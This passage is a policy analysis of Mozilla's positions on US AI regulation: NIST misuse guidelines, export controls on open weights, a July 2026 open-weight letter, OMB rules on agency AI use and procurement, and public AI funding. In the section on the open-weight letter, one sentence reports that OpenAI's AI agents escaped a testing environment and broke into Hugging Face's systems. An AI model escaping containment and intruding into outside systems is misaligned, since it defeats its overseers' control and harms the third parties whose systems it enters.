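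### Guidelines on misuse

Mozilla was more critical of the draft voluntary guidelines on preventing misuse of powerful models that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, published in July 2024. Mozilla (2024) objected that NIST had written them for a company that trains a model itself, controls who can use it and monitors how they use it. Developers can't see how people use a model on their own computers, and collecting that information could violate users' privacy. Mozilla called three of the guidelines' seven objectives (on model theft, checks before deployment and monitoring afterwards) "fundamentally misaligned" with open-source AI.

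It asked NIST to scale the requirements to a project's size or impact, and to describe the risks of each level of access separately, from a chat window to a full download. It also wanted NIST to measure marginal risk, meaning the harm a model makes possible beyond what people could already do with existing technology and information. For example, a chatbot that repeats a recipe for poison adds little marginal risk if anyone can find the recipe with a search engine.

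Mozilla also suggested defining misuse as a violation of the model's licence or terms of service. This would have weakened the guidelines considerably. Open-source licences generally permit use for any purpose, so someone who used a fully open model to commit fraud might not count as misusing it.

NIST published a second draft in January 2025. According to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the new draft put more emphasis on marginal risk, adapted the guidelines for developers of open models, and added material for other companies in the supply chain. All three changes were close to what Mozilla had asked for, but more than 70 experts had commented, so it is hard to know how much Mozilla influenced them.

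Mozilla's comments rest on the principle that a developer's duties should depend on what it knows and controls. Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, gives the example of a 2025 California law that required operating system providers to collect users' ages. Volunteers maintain many versions of Linux, which may have no user accounts in which to record an age, so legislators later exempted systems whose licences let people copy, change and share them. The exemption is sensible for age checks, but a similar one for dangerous AI models would raise Arnold's worry about liability, that developers could escape their duties by publishing the weights.

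### Export controls and weights that nobody can recall

An export control requires a company to get permission before it sends certain technology abroad. This can work for a closed model, whose weights stay on the company's servers. But people in any country can download open weights from a public website, so an export control on them would in practice require a licence to publish. Mozilla's objections to licensing would then apply to the export control too.

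Mozilla raised export controls on open-source AI with BIS in 2024, although the reporting rule contained none. It called them a "blunt instrument" that would obstruct research and competition and would still fail to protect national security, because the government would struggle to enforce them. Mozilla's *Releasing a new paper on openness and artificial intelligence* cites as precedent the old export controls on encryption in web browsers, which Mozilla considers counterproductive. The comparison is good for enforcement but poor for harm, because encryption mostly protects the person using it, while an AI model can help someone attack others.

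The government never imposed the control that Mozilla feared. The first export controls on model weights, which BIS issued in January 2025, covered only closed models (Thompson Hine, 2025). That May, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind them. In its priorities for 2025 and 2026, Mozilla asked the government to affirm NTIA's position on open models. NTIA had found too little evidence of marginal risk to justify restricting open weights, but it wanted to keep the option of restricting future models, so Mozilla was not asking for a permanent exemption.

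Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are public, and this partly determines whether restrictions will ever be justified. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Congress in 2023 that advanced open-source AI was on a "very dangerous path" for this reason. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian (2026), replied in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* that a closed lab can cut off only its own customers, and that the people Amodei feared were never customers. They can choose from two million open models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share them. The labs that release the most capable ones, such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot in China and Mistral in France, are mostly beyond the US government's reach.

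Krikorian's point about customers is weak. Criminals can open accounts too, and a closed lab can watch for abuse and shut them out. The government has also used a closed lab's control over its model. The Congressional Research Service reports that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. The suspension would have achieved much less if people had already downloaded the weights.

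His argument about foreign labs is much stronger. The best open-weight models in late 2026 are Chinese, and an American export control would not stop anyone from downloading them. It would mainly remove their American competitors. Mozilla's claim that export controls would do little for national security therefore looks right for any model no more capable than the Chinese ones.

The argument looks much less convincing for a model well beyond anything already public. The best closed models are still ahead of the best open ones, so if an American lab released the weights of one, attackers everywhere would gain abilities that no Chinese model could have given them. Under Mozilla's own test of marginal risk, that added danger would count against the release.

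China's lead also complicates Mozilla's economic argument for open source. In 2024, Mozilla told BIS that open source makes America more competitive and less dependent on a few companies. An American start-up that builds on Moonshot's Kimi model avoids depending on OpenAI, but it relies on a Chinese company for the next version. That dependence is milder than depending on OpenAI, because Moonshot can't take away weights the start-up has already downloaded.

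### The open-weight letter of July 2026

Two events in July 2026 made open weights a prominent issue in Washington. Moonshot released a powerful new version of Kimi, and OpenAI's AI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Columbia IGP's *Openness as Antidote* reports that Hugging Face could not contain the intrusion with closed American models and turned to a Chinese open-weight model. This is a single incident, reported by an institute that partners with Mozilla on openness, but it supports the claim that defenders benefit from open models.

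The joint statement Mozilla signed on 24 July was an open letter from a coalition led by Nvidia and Microsoft (Fortune, 2026). The letter, published in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), urges policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models and to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power. More than 270 companies and organisations had signed by 3 August. Google and OpenAI joined within days, although both mostly offer closed models, but Anthropic did not, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). In *Open letters about AI development* (2026), the software developer Simon Willison read the letter as an attempt to discourage the government from banning or limiting open-weight models.

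The signatories concede that developers can't control weights after releasing them and that modified versions are hard to trace. They answer that defenders need models as good as the attackers' and that many outsiders can find and fix flaws. This argument is strong for cybersecurity, where a defender who finds a weakness can usually patch it. It is weaker for a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, because defenders can know about the danger and still have no vaccine.

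Mozilla's signature is also slightly at odds with its own definition of openness. The letter says open weights increase transparency, but it does not ask developers to disclose their training data, and a company could sign it without making anything open. Krikorian acknowledged that Mozilla did not always agree with the other signatories, and said it had signed because it believed in the letter's "spirit and substance", particularly the claim that openness may be an important path to safety.

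The lobbying continued into December. *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reported that the Business Software Alliance was making the same case, emphasizing lower costs across industries.

Krikorian thinks the argument over releasing weights focuses on the wrong issue. Citing Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI*, he wrote that open models do about a third of the world's AI work but bring in only about 4 per cent of the money. He attributes the gap to the "harness", the software around a model that determines what it can access, remember and do. A company whose AI assistant has built up months of records in a closed harness may find it hard to leave that harness, even if it could easily replace the model.

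The 4 per cent figure is weaker evidence for this than Krikorian suggests. Many companies can host the same free model, so competition should push its price towards the cost of running it. Low revenue may just mean that customers are getting a good deal. But if he is right about the harness, open weights won't by themselves create the competitive market Mozilla hoped for in 2023. Customers would also need to be able to take their data and records to another supplier, and the July letter contains no request for a rule that would guarantee this.

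## Government as a user, buyer and funder of AI

The federal government buys AI and could find it hard to leave a supplier, but it can set terms for its own purchases without regulating anyone else. Mozilla wanted agencies to test AI before using it on people and to buy from suppliers they could leave. It also wanted the government to pay for computing power and data that outsiders could use.

### How M-24-10 sorted uses of AI

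OMB's memorandum M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), set the Biden administration's main rules for agencies' use of AI. The rules covered AI that agencies built or bought, except in national security systems. The requirements depended on how an agency used the AI, no matter how simple the technology was.

A use was "safety-impacting" if the AI's output produced an action, or was a principal basis for a decision, that could significantly affect people's lives or well-being, the environment, critical infrastructure or sensitive government assets. It was "rights-impacting" if the output was a principal basis for a decision about a particular person or organisation that had a legal or similarly significant effect on their civil rights, equal opportunities or access to public services. Some uses, such as medical diagnosis,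 were both. The new safeguards did not apply to other uses, though agencies generally still had to list those uses in a public inventory.

OMB also published lists of uses it presumed to be safety-impacting, such as running an electrical grid, or rights-impacting, such as assessing asylum seekers. An agency's chief AI officer could override the presumption only after a written risk assessment and had to report the decision to OMB within 30 days.

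For both categories, agencies had to assess the AI's likely effects, test it in realistic conditions and have the results reviewed by someone who had not helped develop the AI. They then had to monitor it, train its operators, give public notice and make sure people could intervene. For rights-impacting uses, agencies also had to check for discrimination, consult the people affected, tell them about decisions that went against them, and offer human review and a way to opt out where practicable. Agencies had to do all this by 1 December 2024 or stop using the AI, unless they obtained an extension or a waiver.

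Mozilla's *How the U.S. Government is leading by example on artificial intelligence* gives digitizing paper documents as an example of low-risk AI use. An agency that used AI to turn old files into searchable text would normally have had to list the system in its inventory and do little else. But the risk category could change with the use. OMB explained in its reply to public comments, *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), that software for summarising text needs different testing for veterans' benefit applications than for news articles. Digitizing is not always low-risk either. If a scanner misreads a date of birth, someone could lose a pension, even if nobody would call the scan a "principal basis" for the decision.

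Its other example was filtering résumés. An agency might receive 2,000 applications for ten jobs and buy software that passes the 100 it ranks highest to a manager. OMB presumed that screening job applicants was rights-impacting, so the agency would have to record what it expected to gain and whether the vendor's data suited the task. If the vendor kept the model secret, the agency could test it on sample résumés. The agency would also have to compare the filter's accuracy across demographic groups and check whether something like graduation year was standing in for age. If it could not adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination, it would have to stop using the filter for its decisions. The agency would have to tell rejected applicants that AI had counted against them, and they could ask a person to review the decision.

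### The draft, the final version and Mozilla's response

OMB had published a draft of the memorandum on 1 November 2023 and invited comments until 5 December in its *Request for Comments on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management* (2023). Mozilla's documented response is to the final memorandum. In November 2024, Mozilla gave examples of its past comments on AI, naming filings to NTIA and NIST but none to OMB.

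OMB changed the text in response to the 208 submissions it received. Several commenters wanted agencies to share AI code, models and data, and OMB added a section requiring it. Others thought chief AI officers had too much freedom to waive the safeguards, so OMB required the officers to recertify each waiver every year and publish a summary of the reasons. It also gave agencies four more months to comply. But it refused to ban any uses outright, including predictive policing and emotion recognition, and did not prescribe contract terms, leaving procurement to a later memorandum.

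Mozilla was "thrilled" with the result. It praised the focus on risky uses, the testing, the human overrides and the public inventories. It particularly liked that the rules covered both AI that agencies built and AI they bought, since an agency could otherwise have avoided the rules by hiring a contractor. Its main complaint was about procurement, where it wanted more explicit open-source requirements to make agencies less dependent on particular vendors.

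M-24-10 did require agencies to publish code and model weights as open source, but the requirement covered only custom-developed code and had exceptions for security, privacy, contracts and other legal limits. An agency might therefore have to publish a fraud detector built for it, but not a commercial chatbot it subscribed to. For purchases, OMB only recommended that agencies promote competition and keep enough rights over their data to avoid vendor lock-in (dependence on one supplier because switching would cost too much).

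### The open letter and the replacement memorandum

In January 2025 President Trump ordered OMB to revise these rules. In an open letter on 30 January, a coalition that included Mozilla asked the White House to keep testing and transparency requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that help to allocate veterans' care or review retirement benefits. The coalition tailored its arguments to a Republican administration. In the version published by the Consumer Federation of America, it compared testing AI to testing planes, warned that untested systems would waste taxpayers' money, and cited an order from Trump's first term that already required agencies to test their AI regularly. It also said that the issue was not "ideological bias", one of the new order's targets. Mozilla's *Open Letter to the White House*, a shorter version that the public could sign online, warned that agencies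 might deploy untested AI "with no public accountability".

That did not happen, at least on paper. On 3 April 2025 OMB replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). The new memo merged the two risk categories into one, "high-impact", and kept the impact assessments, testing, monitoring, human oversight and inventories. The safeguards would still normally not apply to digitizing old files, and would still apply to the résumé filter, but with weaker protection for applicants.

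| Rule for the résumé filter | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| When OMB presumes that the safeguards apply | The filter controls or significantly influences the outcome | The filter is a principal basis for the decision |
| Testing before use | Required | Required, but small, short pilots are exempt |
| Discrimination | Compare performance across demographic groups and reduce harmful disparities | Describe any data on protected groups and any plans to reduce unlawful discrimination; monitor for violations of civil rights law |
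| Telling rejected applicants | Required, within legal limits | No separate duty |
| Human review and appeal | Where practicable | When appropriate |
| Opting out | Where practicable | Only in pilots, when possible |

The lack of a duty to tell applicants that software rejected them probably matters most, because applicants who do not know this have little reason to appeal.

The White House's *Fact Sheet* described the new policies as a fundamental shift, while Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* took the opposite view. Brookings seems closer to the truth about agencies' internal procedures, but the change is considerable for a person whose résumé AI software rejects.

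OMB therefore kept most of what the letter requested. But the letter did not mention opt-outs, notices to individuals or tests for discrimination, although Mozilla had praised opt-outs and protection against bias the year before. Leaving these provisions out was probably a sensible tactic, and OMB might have dropped them anyway, but the letter therefore did not defend the provisions most at risk.

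There is little evidence that Mozilla's letter changed OMB's decision, and OMB could have reached the same result without it. Federal law already required the inventories, and Trump's earlier order covered testing. EPIC (2025) and more than a dozen other groups also asked OMB in March to keep the inventories and minimum practices.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they were following the new minimum practices. The Federation of American Scientists described the new system in 2026 as similar to the old one but more flexible and more dependent on each agency. Under M-25-21, an agency official can decide that a listed use is not high-impact by notifying the chief AI officer in writing. M-24-10 had reserved that decision for the chief AI officer. The agency must normally publish a summary of the decision and its reasons, but two agencies could still buy the same résumé filter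 and treat it differently.

### Can federal purchasing create better markets?

Rules on federal purchases could also affect AI that the government never uses. Mozilla expected M-24-10 to have a large effect on the market because the US government is the world's largest buyer of goods and services, and agencies would now have a reason to buy only AI that complied. Suppose the résumé vendor must show that its filter treats men and women alike before an agency will use it. The vendor can then show the same test results to banks and hospitals. Competitors may have to provide similar evidence, which would bring more customers to companies that do such testing, even without a law on private hiring.

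M-24-10 did less to create demand for outside auditors, privacy-enhancing technologies or open source. Its "independent" evaluator could be another office in the same agency, so agencies could comply without hiring an outside auditor. It did not require privacy-enhancing technologies, although Surman had told the Senate forum that agencies should encourage investment in them. Its open-source duty mostly concerned what agencies released. Also, being the largest buyer of goods in general does not necessarily make the federal government the largest buyer of AI.

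A vendor may not be able to test a system once and sell it everywhere. Commenters had asked OMB for a single form that every agency would accept. OMB promised shared templates but refused to approve AI through the government's central security programme for cloud services, because the risks depend on how each agency uses a system. If that is right, a hospital can learn only a limited amount about how the filter will treat its nurses from a test on applicants for federal jobs. The vendor's documentation and testing methods would still carry over, so the wider market would get some benefit, but less than if one test were enough for every buyer.

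As long as closed models are more capable than open ones, a rule that agencies must always buy open source would sometimes harm the public. If a closed model misread 1 per cent of benefit claims and the best open one misread 2 per cent, choosing the open model would add 10,000 errors for every million claims. But a small difference in ability may not matter for a task like digitizing old files, and an agency can run a downloaded open model on its own computers without sending records to a vendor.

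Mozilla's request in March 2025 was modest enough that this objection does not defeat it. Mozilla hoped that governments would "increasingly adopt" open-source models to save money, work more efficiently and avoid lock-in. Its evidence on cost was a McKinsey report, produced in collaboration with Mozilla, in which 60 per cent of decision-makers said that open-source AI cost less to implement than proprietary tools. This gives the request some support, but lower implementation costs would not make up for a model that did the job badly.

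Another objection is that procurement rules slow agencies down. Greg Barbaccia, of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer, told the White House (2025) that agencies had fallen behind on AI largely because of "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes". He was promoting the new memoranda, so he had an interest in saying this, but the Federation of American Scientists also found that agencies and vendors could struggle with the layers of guidance, especially in working out when to assess risks during a purchase.

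Mozilla should take this objection seriously, because it resembles its own case against licensing. If only large contractors can afford the paperwork, strict purchasing rules could leave agencies with the same few suppliers that Mozilla wanted them to escape. That is a good reason to standardise the paperwork and save the heavy requirements for risky uses, but not to skip testing, since a faulty benefits system can do far more harm than a delayed one.

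The Trump administration moved toward Mozilla's position on vendor lock-in. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), known as M-25-22, told agencies to consider whether they could move their data and whether products would work together, to avoid "significant and costly dependencies on a single vendor". It replaced a Biden-era memorandum that had also promoted competition, so the policy did not start with Mozilla's 2025 requests.

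M-25-21 told agencies to maximize their use of AI developed in the US, but it did not add the open-source purchasing requirement that Mozilla had wanted since 2024. Because China leads in open-weight models, an agency that wants an American model it can run itself may have to accept a less capable system.

The government can use federal contracts to reward AI vendors for careful testing, but it can also use them to reward vendors for giving answers that the current president likes, which has nothing to do with Mozilla's aims. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to avoid "woke" AI. The next month more than 30 groups, including Public Citizen and the Consumer Federation of America, used that order to argue that OMB should keep xAI's Grok out of federal agencies, according to Axios' *Civil rights groups urge gov to drop Grok* (2025). They called Grok ideologically biased and said it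 lacked safety testing.

### Public AI

Mozilla proposes "public AI", meaning publicly funded computing, data and models that serve the public. This is meant to help institutions such as universities that cannot afford the computers to build their own AI, a problem that buying AI on better terms does not solve. Mozilla published a paper on the idea in September 2024 and has supported two federal programmes as starting points.

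The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which began as a pilot in 2024, gives researchers access to computing power, data and models. Mozilla wants it to serve small businesses as well, which would help them with the computing costs that remain even when model weights are free. But companies contribute some of NAIRR's resources, so researchers who use it still partly depend on those companies.

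The other was the Energy Department's planned programme, Frontiers in AI for Science, Security and Technology (FASST), which would have drawn on the department's national laboratories and supercomputers. In its November 2024 comment, Mozilla asked the department to make the programme's models, datasets and tools "public by default". The department has scientific data that few others could collect, such as results from government laboratories and information about materials. If it published this data in a usable form, a small team working on a better battery could train a model without first running thousands of experiments.

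Mozilla wanted the department to go beyond the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI by also releasing training data. It also suggested buying chips from American start-ups, offering prizes for work with no immediate commercial use, and helping small institutions adapt the models. An early government order can keep a new chip company in business until it has other customers, though the department would risk the chips performing worse than expected.

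The comment was weakest on security, even though the word is in the programme's name. The department had asked how to weigh the benefits of open models against threats to national security. Mozilla replied that closed models carry risks too and that rapid spread, which it called a double-edged sword, suits America's entrepreneurial economy. It limited its request for open scientific data to unclassified material but gave no test for deciding which models to withhold. A model trained on harmless chemistry papers might still help someone make a weapon. Mozilla could reasonably have based a test on the exceptions in M-24-10, which let agencies withhold code that posed an identifiable risk to security or safety.

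Mozilla recommended that the department work with "ecosystem connectors like Mozilla" and consider hiring civil society organisations directly. It was proposing a larger role for organisations like itself and so had something to gain, though that does not make the advice wrong.

FASST did not go ahead in the form Mozilla discussed. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department programme with a similar aim of combining federal supercomputers and scientific data for AI research.

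### The AI Action Plan

Mozilla made many of the same proposals in March 2025, in response to the White House's request for suggestions for its AI Action Plan. According to MLex, it called for "well-designed regulation" as well as public investment. It supported NAIRR, asked for more government use of open-source AI and opposed export controls on open models. It also asked for funding for community colleges and public universities, apprenticeships and retraining, and cited Dakota State University's partnership with Army Cyber as a model for training programmes.

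More unusually, Mozilla asked the government to work with industry to collect and share figures on how much electricity AI uses, arguing that the country cannot plan its power grids properly without them. In its earlier FASST comment, Mozilla had gone further and asked the Energy Department to publish figures for its own models and to require them from companies that supplied it with computing, covering everything from chip manufacture to a data centre's daily water use. The earlier proposal seems better, because companies can decline a request to share figures, but a department can make disclosure a condition of a contract.

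*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, encouraged open-source and open-weight models, supported the long-term operation of NAIRR, called for better scientific datasets and promoted worker training. Mozilla had asked for all of these, but so had others. The AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI, recommended government use of open models, a formal NAIRR and no export controls on open models. IBM also praised open source and suggested funding NAIRR, according to Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance*.

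Mozilla's influence is better judged by the requests that few others made. Of the filings that Axios summarised, only Mozilla's asked for data on AI's resource use and for new antitrust legislation to help smaller companies compete. The plan's energy chapter was mainly about supplying more power. On antitrust, the plan called for a review of FTC investigations begun under President Biden, to make sure that they did not "unduly burden AI innovation".
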